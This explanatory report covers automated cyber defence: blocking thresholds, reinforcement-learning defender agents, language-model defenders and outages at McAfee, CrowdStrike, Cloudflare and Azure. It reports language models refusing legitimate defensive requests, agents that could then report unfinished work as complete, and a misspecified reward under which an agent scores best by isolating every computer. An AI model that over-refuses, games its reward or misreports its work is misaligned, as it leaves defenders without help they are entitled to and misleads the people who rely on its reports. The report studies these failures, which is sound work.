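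Some organisations write their own responses as playbooks, prepared sequences of steps that software runs when a condition is met. Check Point's *Isolate potentially infected Microsoft Defender device (enforced by Endpoint)* describes a playbook that isolates a computer when it has a severe infection. An administrator chooses how long the isolation lasts and whether it needs approval. Such a playbook is automated, not autonomous, by the Defense Science Board's definition. Every step relies on the first finding, so if the infection report was false, a longer playbook might wrongly isolate the computer, suspend its user and revoke the passwords stored on it.

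### When is a block worth its cost?

How sure the software should be before it blocks depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the traffic is hostile, *L* the loss if an attack gets through, and *C* the cost of blocking harmless traffic. Allowing the traffic loses *p* × *L* on average. Blocking it loses (1 − *p*) × *C* on average. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

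*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

Adding *p* × *C* to both sides gives *p* × (*C* + *L*) > *C*, so the software should block when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The formula assumes that a block stops the attack completely and that blocking a hostile connection costs nothing.

Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $100,000. If a wrong block keeps a customer off its website for a while and costs $500, the threshold is 500/100,500, or about 0.5%. If a wrong block would halt a factory and cost $1,000,000, the threshold is 1,000,000/1,100,000, or about 91%. The connection that looked suspicious on two counts, with a 33% probability of being an attack, should be blocked in the first case and allowed in the second, on the same evidence.

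One correct block saves enough to cover the cost of *L*/*C* wrong ones. In the first case *L*/*C* is 200, so cheap blocks can be worthwhile even when nearly all of them are mistakes. The detector in the earlier example would cut off about 1,000 harmless connections a day to stop 10 hostile ones. At $500 each, the mistakes cost $500,000, while stopping ten separate attacks saves about $1,000,000.

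This result depends on what counts as one attack. If all ten hostile events belong to a single intrusion, the blocks save only $100,000, and the company would do better to switch blocking off. *L* is the loss per attack, so a program that applies it to every packet or log record will block far too much traffic.

The cost of a block usually grows with time, which is another reason for blocks to expire. If a wrong block costs $50 a minute, ten minutes cost $500 and the threshold for blocking is 0.5%. A full day costs $72,000 and raises the threshold to 42%. Software can therefore block briefly on weak evidence and gather more in the meantime, provided the short block holds the attacker off.

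The same reasoning applies to weaker responses, such as a challenge. Suppose a challenge causes a harmless visitor $5 worth of annoyance and stops 80% of attacks. It then has a lower average loss than doing nothing once *p* exceeds about 0.006%, and a $500 block has a lower average loss than the challenge once *p* exceeds about 2.4%. A product with several responses can therefore do less harm than one that can only pass or drop traffic.

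Average precision is a poor substitute for *p*, the probability that a particular isolation is right. If software makes 1,000 automatic isolations, of which 980 are certain to be right and 20 have an even chance, its expected precision is 99%. But if a wrong isolation costs $1,000,000 and an attack costs $100,000, each doubtful isolation has an expected cost of $500,000 and avoids an expected loss of only $50,000, so the software should not make it.

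### Where the rule breaks down

*C*, the cost of a wrong block, is usually unknown. The software can measure a connection's size and origin, but these do not show whether it carries a newsletter or a pharmacy's prescriptions. When *C* is small compared with *L*, the threshold is almost proportional to *C*, so a tenfold error in *C* causes a nearly tenfold error in the threshold. If a wrong block really costs $5,000, the threshold should be 4.8%. A program that assumes $500 will block traffic with only a 1% chance of being an attack, and each such block will lose about $4,000 more on average than letting the traffic through.

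The people who set the threshold may also not be the ones harmed when the software blocks legitimate traffic. A security supplier may lose a customer who suffers a break-in. If its software turns away a stranger who wanted to visit the customer's website, the supplier loses nothing, and the customer may never hear of it. Both therefore have a reason to underestimate *C*, which makes the software block more than it should.

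The formula also treats each decision separately, which is wrong when many errors happen together. Suppose a laboratory has 40 interchangeable computers. Isolating one by mistake costs $500, because the others take over its work, but isolating all 40 stops the laboratory and costs $1,000,000. If one faulty pattern flags all 40, a program that evaluates each computer separately will apply the 0.5% threshold 40 times. The threshold for isolating all 40 as a single decision is 91%, with the same $100,000 at stake from the attack. A program can avoid this mistake only if it tracks how many blocks are based on the same evidence.

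The greatest difficulty is that an opponent can influence *p*. In the third quarter of 2025 a botnet sent Cloudflare a flood of 29.7 terabits a second and randomised various packet features so that the packets would have less in common. Cloudflare reports that its systems stopped this attack too. Attackers can also spread traffic over many neighbouring addresses, which is known as carpet-bombing. Help Net Security reports that this method made up 4.5% of the attacks Netscout observed in the first half of 2026. If the software acts when one address receives 100 megabits a second, an attacker can send 90 megabits a second to each of 256 addresses. No address crosses the threshold, but the network they share receives 23 gigabits a second. The defender can block the whole range, but that also cuts off the customers who use it.

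A low threshold can also be exploited. If 0.5% is enough for a block, an opponent can cut off a company's customers by making the customers' traffic look only slightly suspicious.

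## How well do learning agents defend a network on their own?

The blocking threshold treats each connection as a separate decision. But an intrusion takes many steps, and the best response to one step depends on what the attacker and the defender do next. Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, to make sequences of decisions like this. The agent tries actions in a practice environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually favours the actions that lead to a higher total reward.

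### Defence as a learning problem

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. A state might record which computers the attacker controls. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of

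*r*₀ + *γ* × *r*₁ + *γ*² × *r*₂ + …

where *r*₀ is the reward now, *r*₁ the reward one step later, and so on. With *γ* at 0.99, a loss 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as the same loss now.

A network defender never sees the full state of the network and must act on alerts and logs, some of them false. These may not show that an attacker holds a stolen password or has hidden a program on a server. An odd login may mean little by itself but a great deal after a burst of failed logins on a neighbouring computer, so the agent needs some memory of what it has observed.

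A defending agent has only a few actions available: it can keep monitoring, analyse one computer more closely, remove a malicious program, restore a computer from a clean copy, isolate a computer, or set up a decoy, which is a fake service that reveals anyone who uses it. Actions take time and cause disruption. In one widely used simulator, analysis takes two steps and a restore takes five, and the agent can do nothing else until it finishes.

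The reward subtracts points for the attacker's damage and for the disruption the defending agent causes. Without the second penalty, the agent could disconnect every computer and never lose a point.

### A reward that makes isolating everything the best policy

The second penalty can also be too small. Suppose an intruder gets into an office network of 20 computers on one day in ten. If nobody responds, the intruder controls six of the computers for ten hours. The agent loses 10 points for every hour that each computer is under the intruder's control. An agent that does nothing therefore loses 600 points on a day with an intrusion, or an average of 60 points a day.

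Another policy isolates a computer whenever an alarm sounds. It stops four intrusions in five after the intruder has held one computer for two hours (20 points) and misses the rest (600 points each). Its average damage is 0.1 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 600), or 13.6 points a day. It also takes computers offline for eight computer-hours a day, mostly because of false alarms. Isolating all 20 computers all day prevents all damage but takes them offline for 480 computer-hours.

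Suppose an hour offline does a tenth as much harm as an hour under the intruder's control, so its penalty should be 1 point, but the designer sets it to 0.01.

| Policy | Damage per day | Hours offline | Total at 0.01 points an hour | Total at 1 point an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Isolate on an alarm | 13.6 | 8 | 13.7 | 21.6 |
| Isolate everything | 0 | 480 | 4.8 | 480 |

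If the penalty for isolation is below about 0.03 points an hour, the highest-scoring policy is to isolate everything, which shuts down the office. Training would not reveal that the penalty was too low, because the agent's score would be excellent. The penalty can also be too high, since above about 5.8 points an hour the highest-scoring of the three policies is to do nothing.

In *SoK*, McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning (which uses neural networks) to security. They judged that 17 had modelled their security task incorrectly and that six more had made minor modelling errors. They noted that such errors are hard to spot because the policy still earns high rewards, and gave the example of a policy that locks every account because of a misaligned reward.

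### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to CAGE

The first well-known contest between autonomous defenders, the Cyber Grand Challenge run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, did not depend on reinforcement learning. In the final, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, seven machines had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, patch their own copies, and prove that they could exploit their rivals' copies, without human help. A machine lost points if its patches broke a program or slowed it down. The winner, Mayhem, then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference and finished last.

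Mayhem and its rivals mainly analysed and repaired programs. Later research turned to agents that respond to an intruder already inside a network. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes a collaboration that British, American and Canadian defence research bodies formalised in 2024, with the stated goal of fully autonomous cyber defence. A wider partnership that adds Australia and New Zealand supports the CAGE challenges, public contests in which researchers submit defending agents.

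All the CAGE challenges use a simulator called CybORG. According to *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023), the first two simulated a small office network and the third a network of drones. The second challenge's network had 13 computers in three sections, one of which held a critical server. One scripted attacker headed straight for that server, and another tried to take over the whole network on the way to it.

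*Automated Cyber Defence* (2023) reports that hierarchical agents won both of the first two challenges. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the first winner's designers trained a separate policy against each of the two scripted attackers, then a third policy that only chose which of the first two to use. This design suited the contest because the scoring used the same attackers as the training, so the win is weak evidence of how the agent would handle an unfamiliar attacker.

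*Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a winning agent lost an average of 8.09 points over 100 steps against the direct attacker and 4.58 against the wandering one, in 1,000 episodes each. The agent loses 10 points for each step the critical server is compromised. These averages don't establish the paper's conclusion that on average the server is never compromised. If the attacker held the server for ten steps in one episode out of 20, those steps would add only 5 points to the average loss.

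### What a CAGE score measures

The fourth challenge gives a team of agents a larger network to defend. The team loses points for work simulated users lose, services they cannot reach, and damage the attacker does. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Two entries with public code, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, have become the standard comparisons for new defenders.

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran both entries and obtained average scores of −191 and −131, close to the published figures. The simulator deducts one point for every restore action, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. This penalty made up 41% of KEEP's loss and about 40 of the 51 points that separated the two defenders in a direct comparison. H-MARL's lead therefore came mostly from restoring fewer computers, and much less from limiting the attacker's damage.

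The simulator also silently discards any order sent to an agent that is still busy with an earlier one, but it still deducts points for a discarded restore. KEEP normally checks whether its agents are busy. When the researchers switched that check off, KEEP lost another 100 points per episode, almost all from penalties for restores.

Chance affects the rankings too. The standard test fixes the simulated network's random events but not the defender's own random choices. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6 points, more than the 4.65-point gap between first and second place on the official leaderboard.

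Changing the attacker mattered far more. Rice and colleagues wrote a version of the attacker that gains full control of computers faster, returns to those it already controls, and spends more of its time doing damage. KEEP's average fell to −1,116 and H-MARL's to −843, about six times their earlier losses. H-MARL still scored higher, but neither original score indicated how large the drop would be.

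### A test on 37 virtual machines

A cyber range is a closed network of real or virtual computers on which people practise attack and defence. It is slower than a simulator but runs real operating systems and security tools. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, September 2026) reports a test on a range belonging to the Swedish Defence Research Agency. The network had 37 virtual machines, most running Windows, and imitated an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries.

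Most earlier agents are built for a fixed list of computers and need retraining when the network changes. This one is relational, meaning it reads a database of facts, such as which computer belongs to which section and which shows signs of a break-in, and applies the same learned rules to however many computers the database contains. The researchers trained it in a simulator for two million steps, then ran it on the range without further training. Removing up to three computers before an episode did not significantly change its results.

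In each two-hour episode, an automated attack tool called Lore tried to take over machines. In its "guided" setting, Lore ignored machines that were not on the fastest path to the payroll server, while in its "exploratory" setting it chose targets more randomly. The software collected new alerts every 30 seconds. If anything had changed, the agent could shut down one machine, cut one off from other sections of the network, or wait, but it had no command to bring a machine back.

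An outside party had rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every step, the agent lost points equal to the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine under Lore's control, and the availability rating of each machine that the agent had shut down. The penalty for blocking a machine's outside connections was half the penalty for shutting it down. An employee's workstation had an availability rating of 5, so an agent that shut one down by mistake at the start would lose 5 points at each of 240 steps, or 1,200 in all.

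The researchers compared two versions of the agent. One trained on perfect alerts, and the other trained with 1% false alerts and 1% missed ones. The baseline was a fixed rule that shut down or blocked any machine that showed a sign of attack. They also ran episodes with no defence at all, and asked five people with experience in log analysis to do the same job with the same two commands. These are the average costs with simulated employees at work on the network, where lower is better:

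| Defender | Guided attacker | Exploratory attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody acts | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Agent trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on perfect alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |

The agent trained with false alerts beat the fixed rule against both attackers, but the agent trained on perfect alerts did worse than the rule because it acted more often and shut off more machines. Against the guided attacker, every software defender did worse than no defence. The better agent cut damage from 2,883 to 1,655 but caused 4,157 points of disruption, so on these figures damage would have to count about 3.4 times as much for the agent to be worth running.

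Against the exploratory attacker, the same agent did reduce the total cost by about a fifth, but its results varied widely between episodes (mean 8,597, standard deviation 4,745). Averaged equally over the four combinations of attacker and simulated employees (present or absent), its cost was about 6,350, compared with 6,920 for doing nothing.

False alerts explain much of this. The researchers ran the network without an attacker, so they counted every sign of attack as false. For each type of sign, the chance of a false alert in a 30-second step was 1.7% without simulated employees and 3.3% with them, both above the 1% used in training. Over 240 steps, a 3.3% chance produces about eight false alerts of each type. With simulated employees present, penalties against the guided attacker rose by about 80% for the better agent, 100% for the fixed rule and 110% for the other agent.

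People handled false alerts much better than the agents did. Against the exploratory attacker, they lost only 1,069 points to disruption, compared with 5,565 for the better agent, and they also let through less damage. Against the guided attacker, however, they did no better than no defence. Both samples were small, with three people facing the guided attacker and two the exploratory one. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation, mainly because it is sensitive to false alerts.

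### Language models as defenders

A language model already has general knowledge of computers and attacks, so it can write a firewall rule without first training on a simulated network. It is harder to find out whether the rule works before deploying it on a network that people depend on.

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) tests countermeasures by running the same scripted attack before and after each one is applied. The attack runs on an emulated network whose firewalls, switches and routers use real manufacturers' software. After the first run, one copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini suggests a countermeasure, another writes the device commands, and a third criticises them for up to five rounds. The countermeasure succeeds if a smaller share of the attack's steps work in the second run and the compromised computer can still reach one internal machine and one website.

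The full system succeeded in 46.7% of its attempts, compared with 38.6% for separate copies of the model without repeated criticism and 10.7% for a single copy doing all three jobs. Each attempt with the full system cost $0.47 and took about two minutes. The measure of success is lenient, because a rule that disabled the payroll program could pass both connection checks, and stopping one step does not necessarily stop the attack. When the researchers kept successful countermeasures in place and added more, the share of attack steps that worked fell by about 52 percentage points and then levelled off.

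The model was much better at changing settings on individual computers than at filtering traffic. Restricting which accounts could run certain programs worked in 82% of 39 attempts, and tightening permissions and passwords worked in 63% of 341. Filtering traffic at firewalls and routers worked in only 5.8% of 139. The rules were usually written correctly, but the model put them on a device that the attack traffic did not pass through, or after a rule that had already allowed it. The system did not install any countermeasures on a working network, and its designers expect engineers to review each one before installation.

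Other systems let the model's decision take effect immediately. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) limits the risk by placing a fixed check between the model and the network. The model investigates an alert through a limited number of searches and must end with a report in a set format that names a target and a permitted action. Ordinary code rejects any report that is malformed or asks for something else. In one trial, harmless monitoring traffic and an attacker's control channel went to the same address, and the model correctly named only the port the attacker was using.

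The system contained 13 of 18 emulated ransomware-style attacks, and the block took effect 26 to 76 seconds after the model received its first instructions. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five of six, and GPT-4o mini in two of six. In the five failures the attacker infected seven computers and copied four files. Every trial included an attack, so the experiment did not measure how often the system would cut off harmless traffic, the main weakness of the agents on the Swedish range.

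### Models that refuse to help defenders

Developers train language models to refuse requests that could help an attacker, but defenders often need to ask about the same things. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) measured how often this training hinders defenders. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so every request had a legitimate purpose. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024. A program counted replies that contained typical refusal phrases or gave vague answers without practical detail.

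The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The rates varied greatly with the task:

| Task | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. They also refused students who said they were authorised more often (21.8%) than those who did not (11.6%). Students may have mentioned their authority mainly in sensitive requests, but this probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because removing the statement from the same requests lowered the rate to 13.7%. The researchers suggest that models may treat a claim of authority as a sign of deception,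 since attackers also make such claims.

When a model refuses a request, a student can rephrase it or do the job by hand. An agent working alone may receive a refusal where it expected commands, and if the surrounding program accepts any reply as a finished step, it will report the server as secured. Campbell and colleagues argue that agents could fail silently in this way, but they tested single requests, not agents. If refusals were independent and occurred at the rates they measured, an agent that had to analyse malicious software, respond to the incident and then secure the system would complete all three steps without a refusal only about 30% of the time.

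Newer models may behave differently, although models still refused requests from responders at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an attack in July 2026. A format check like the one in PocketAgents would at least make a refusal visible. In four of that system's five failures, the model replied with analysis but no valid report, and the software recorded the reply as rejected. The attacks still succeeded because nothing else was in place to respond.

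### From simulators to live networks

Reinforcement learning needs far more practice than a live network could provide. The agents on the Swedish range trained for two million steps, which at 30 seconds each would take almost two years of continuous attack. An untrained agent would also spend much of that time shutting down the wrong machines. Researchers therefore train agents in simulators, which leave out many things that happen on real computers.

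Several problems surprised Nyberg and colleagues. Some shutdown commands never ran because a queue was full. An early version of the blocking command also cut off the blocked machine's own alerts, so the agent could no longer detect anything there. Simulated employees turned machines back on after the agent had shut them down. At one stage the attack tool was malfunctioning, but the researchers thought the defenders had stopped it until they compared the results with episodes in which no defender acted.

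Agents can also look better on recorded traffic than they would on a live network. In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) report a false-positive rate of 1.8% on a public dataset, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier methods, with a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 96.1%. Their false-positive rate, precision and recall are consistent with one another only if attacks made up roughly 86% of the test data. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 0.05% at the base rate in the earlier example, 10 hostile events in a million.

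The evidence for learning agents and language-model defenders comes from settings that differ in how closely they resemble a working network:

| Evidence | Where the defender acted |
|---|---|
| CAGE scores, including those of Rice and colleagues | A simulator, with no real traffic |
| Zhang and colleagues | Recorded traffic |
| Barbieri and colleagues | Emulated computers under a scripted attack |
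| Frydman and colleagues | An emulated network with real device software and Linux computers |
| Nyberg and colleagues | 37 virtual machines with real operating systems, simulated employees and an automated attacker |
| Campbell and colleagues | Nowhere: the models answered requests from people who were defending live competition systems |

None of these involved a learning agent or language model acting on a network that an organisation was using. Rice and colleagues know of no defender in live use that chooses its responses by reinforcement learning, though playbooks already isolate computers without a person's approval. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of people who build and use training environments to propose a framework for analysing the interface between a simulator and the real system it represents.

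## How does defence software cause outages?

Defence software much simpler than these learning agents has guarded working networks for decades, and has sometimes shut down the computers it was supposed to protect. Some of these outages happened because the software wrongly identified something harmless as an attack, but the largest had other causes.

### Three kinds of failure

Defence software can cause an outage in three ways:

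- In a wrong judgement, the software runs as its makers intended but classifies a harmless file or connection as hostile, and then blocks or removes it.
- A defective update breaks the defence itself. The software crashes or stops working before it reaches any verdict, and other programs that depend on it stop too.
- In a harmful response, the software correctly detects an attack or an overload, but its countermeasure adds to the load it was meant to relieve.

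These failures need different remedies. A higher blocking threshold reduces wrong judgements but doesn't stop a program from crashing. Human approval of each block doesn't help with a defective update, because there is no block to approve. One failure can also cause another, as when a broken update feeds false data to a model, which then makes wrong judgements.

### Wrong judgements: McAfee and Microsoft Defender

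On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released virus description file 5958. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, the file made McAfee's scanner mistake svchost.exe for a virus, according to *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), a notice from US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its own services. Microsoft (2010) warned that the computer would restart repeatedly once the scanner had quarantined svchost.exe.

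The legitimate svchost.exe could plausibly be mistaken for malware, since malicious programs often inject themselves into it, as Krebs on Security (2010) noted that day. McAfee withdrew the update from its servers for corporate customers and issued a corrected one, but the correction could not easily reach a computer that kept restarting. Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs* reported early estimates of 30,000 or more affected machines.

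McAfee had made a similar mistake before. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *McAfee 4715 DAT False Positive Deletion Reports Follow-up*, an earlier file caused the scanner to flag legitimate programs, including Microsoft Excel. One user reported 3,700 quarantined files on more than 100 computers. Another warned that the damage would be worse where the scanner quarantined or deleted files by default. A scanner set only to report what it found would have raised many false alarms but removed no programs.

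These wrong judgements were hardly errors of autonomy, because the scanner was an automated system by the Defense Science Board's definition. It compared files with a pattern that McAfee's staff had written, and it could not choose any course of action other than the one an administrator had set.

The same kind of error occurred in May 2026, when an update caused Microsoft Defender to label two DigiCert root certificates as a severe threat and quarantine them. A computer uses root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) reports that a later update restored the certificates and that Microsoft had not explained the mistake. Security researchers suspected a link to a recent theft at DigiCert, in which an attacker obtained codes for 60 certificates and used some of them to sign malicious software.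 The two root certificates were not involved in the theft, so if the researchers are right, someone wrote a detection rule that was too broad.

In September 2026 Defender wrongly flagged links to Google Search, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender briefly decided Google Search was malware*. Both episodes were much smaller than the worst outages, partly because Microsoft could undo them with an update.

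In another 2026 case, Windows updates from 14 April onwards blocked a driver (a program that lets Windows control a device or disk) that several backup products used. Some users could no longer open their backup images or restore files from them. In this case, Microsoft was right that the driver was dangerous, because it had a serious security flaw that researchers had rated 9.3 out of 10 in 2023. The dispute is over whether the protection was worth the loss of working backups.

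### A defective update: CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that watches for attacks on the computer it runs on. The company regularly sends it files of new patterns to look for, and on 19 July 2024 one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between two numbers.

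In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse named pipes, which are channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 fields of data about each event, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and every pattern released before July accepted any value in the 21st field, so the sensor never had to read it.

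One of the patterns that CrowdStrike released on 19 July required a particular value in the 21st field. The company's validation program approved it because that program was also written as if the sensor supplied 21 values. When the sensor next examined an event of this type, it tried to read the missing value from memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows.

The fault crashed the whole computer because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike loads that part early in start-up so that it can catch malicious software that also starts early. As a result, many computers crashed again each time they restarted. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, Microsoft counted fewer than 1% of all Windows machines as affected, but these included computers at hospitals and airlines.

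The sensor crashed while it was still comparing the event with the pattern, before it had made any judgement. CrowdStrike states that these patterns are separate from the sensor's AI models, so a better model would not have prevented the crash.

Microsoft's certification programme did not catch the mismatch either, because it tests each new version of the sensor with the pattern files that exist at that time. The faulty file arrived five months after the version that introduced the template.

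CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. It extended its tests to every field, began to release pattern files in stages, and let customers choose when to receive them. By 29 July about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online again. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* reports that some organisations needed weeks to recover fully, partly because staff had to roll back or reset individual devices.

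### Fail open, fail closed and fail stale

Designers must decide in advance what happens to network traffic if the defence that checks it breaks. A defence that fails open lets the traffic through unchecked, while one that fails closed blocks it. Either can be right, depending on how much harm an outage or an unchecked connection could do.

Suppose that stopping all traffic costs an organisation *H* for each hour. With the defence switched off, there is a probability *q* in each hour of an attack that the defence would have stopped, and such an attack costs *L*. Failing open is cheaper when

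*q* × *L* < *H*

Suppose an online shop loses $10,000 for each hour offline. If running without its traffic filter carries a 1% chance per hour of a $100,000 attack, the expected loss is $1,000 an hour, so the filter should fail open, letting traffic through when it breaks. A breach of a login system that protects medical records might cost $20,000,000. At the same 1% chance, the expected loss is $200,000 an hour, so if an outage also costs $10,000 an hour, the login system should fail closed, blocking access when it breaks.

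This calculation assumes that the chance of an attack stays the same when the defence fails. Failing open is more dangerous if an attacker notices that a filter is down or can bring it down. The harm from failing closed also varies. A shop can lose an hour of sales, but a hospital that cannot open its records during an emergency may harm a patient.

A program can also fail stale, rejecting a new configuration it cannot read and continuing with the last one that worked. This usually does much less damage than either alternative, though the old configuration does not cover newer attacks. Some systems are slow to fall back on the old configuration. In an outage that began on 30 September 2026, Microsoft's network gateways spent about 30 minutes trying to fetch their configuration before they applied a stored copy, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026).

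CrowdStrike's sensor could not fail open in July 2024 because a kernel fault stops the operating system as well as the program that caused it. The computers effectively failed closed, although nobody had decided that this was better.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare suffered its worst outage since 2019 when a routine database change broke its bot-detection software. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) was written by the company's chief executive, so it comes from the party at fault, but it includes the faulty query and a timeline.

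Cloudflare's bot-detection model scores each web request using traits called "features", which are listed in a file. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to all its servers because bot operators change their methods quickly. The model used about 60 features, and the software set aside memory for at most 200.

At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on the database that produces the file. The change let users see previously hidden details of underlying tables. The query that built the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name without specifying a database, so it now returned the columns of the underlying tables too. Each duplicate became an extra feature. Prince says the file doubled in size, but the number of features must have more than tripled to exceed the limit of 200.

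Cloudflare's servers pass each request through a proxy, a program that relays traffic between visitors and websites. The company was moving customers from an old version of its proxy to a new one, and the two versions failed differently.

Cloudflare's new proxy checked the number of features and found too many. Its programmers had not planned for this check to fail, so the program crashed and visitors saw an error page. CrowdStrike's sensor had lacked a check on the length of its list, but such a check helps only if the software can do something safe when the check fails.

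The old proxy kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots also blocked large numbers of real visitors. A defective update caused these misjudgements. Customers on the old proxy whose rules ignored the score noticed nothing.

#### Why the engineers suspected an attack

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28 by Prince's timeline, though he also puts the start of the failures at 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 and engineers began to investigate a minute later. They suspected a huge denial-of-service attack for three reasons:

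- The network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, so every five minutes the query might run on an updated part and produce a bad file, or on an old part and produce a good one. Internal errors rarely come and go like this.
- Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, went down at the same time. This was a coincidence.
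- The Aisuru botnet had recently launched a series of very large attacks.

The team first tried to restore a storage service that was responding poorly by redirecting traffic and limiting accounts, but neither measure could repair the bad file behind the outage. At 13:05 the engineers moved the storage service and Cloudflare's login product, Access, to an older version of the proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the bot-detection file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, tested an old one, and sent it to the whole network by 14:30. Most traffic then flowed normally, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

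In a later plan, Cloudflare (2025) said the outage lasted about two hours and ten minutes. Prince's timeline shows just over three hours between the first customer errors and the main repair, so the shorter figure probably leaves out part of the disruption.

#### What else failed

Access, which checks employees' identities before they open a company's applications, failed closed. Most people who tried to log in saw an error page, and none of them reached the application. People who had already logged in could continue. Failing closed was inconvenient but is arguably right for a login system.

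Customers also had trouble changing their settings. The login page of Cloudflare's control panel uses the company's own bot challenge, which had stopped working, so only customers who were already logged in could switch off the rule that was blocking real visitors.

Two parts of the outage resembled the third kind of failure, a response that adds load. Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically attached extra information to each error. There were so many errors that this used enough processing power to slow the network. After the repair, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed the control panel until about 15:30.

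Prince said that to prevent similar outages, Cloudflare would treat files it generates as cautiously as files from users, add more switches for disabling a feature everywhere, stop error reports from using up resources, and review how each part of the proxy handles errors.

### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare broke part of its network again while strengthening its firewall against a newly disclosed security flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building web pages. The firewall inspects the start of each web request, and the company wanted to raise the amount it inspects from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte.

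Cloudflare (2025) reports that engineers released this change gradually, then found that an internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Since customers did not depend on the tool, the engineers turned it off through a system that sends changes to every server within seconds.

That system used a "killswitch", which disables a misbehaving rule. Cloudflare had used it many times, but never on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule, but then failed when it looked for the rule's results. This error had been in the code for years.

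| | 18 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Change that triggered it | Database permissions | Switching off an internal test tool |
| New proxy | Crashed | Worked |
| Old proxy | Scored all traffic as bots | Returned errors |
| Reach | Most core traffic | About 28% of web traffic |
| Time to main repair | About three hours | 25 minutes |

Defective updates caused both outages, and neither the bot model nor the firewall had misjudged an attack. The December repair was faster partly because the failure followed one deliberate change and was continuous. Automated alerts arrived within three minutes, and engineers reversed the change 21 minutes after that.

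Cloudflare believed that the improvements it had planned after November would have helped, but it had not finished them. By May 2026 it reported that they were complete. Most configuration changes now reach the network in stages, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects a problem. If the bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, it keeps using the old file, or lets traffic through without a score if there is no old file. Other products block traffic instead where Cloudflare considers an outage better than unprotected service.

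Some outages at security companies don't involve their defences. Cloudflare (2026), for example, describes a February 2026 outage that began in the system that manages customers' internet addresses.

### A harmful response: Azure, July 2024

A defence can stop an attack and still contribute to an outage, as happened with Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, on 30 July 2024. Between 10:15 and 10:45 UTC, attackers sent a flood of connection requests to several sites of Azure Front Door, which delivers web traffic to Microsoft's and its customers' services. Azure's denial-of-service protection handled the flood automatically, with little effect on customers, but the outage began an hour after the attack ended.

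Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024) reproduces Microsoft's preliminary review. During the attack, traffic passed through the protection system to be filtered. At 11:45 the protection began to switch off and return traffic to its normal route. At one site in Europe a local power outage prevented this, so traffic within Europe continued to pass through the filters.

According to Microsoft, that would have caused no harm on its own. But an older, unrelated configuration error sent traffic from outside Europe to the same protection system. The combined traffic congested it, and customers in several regions had delays and failed connections.

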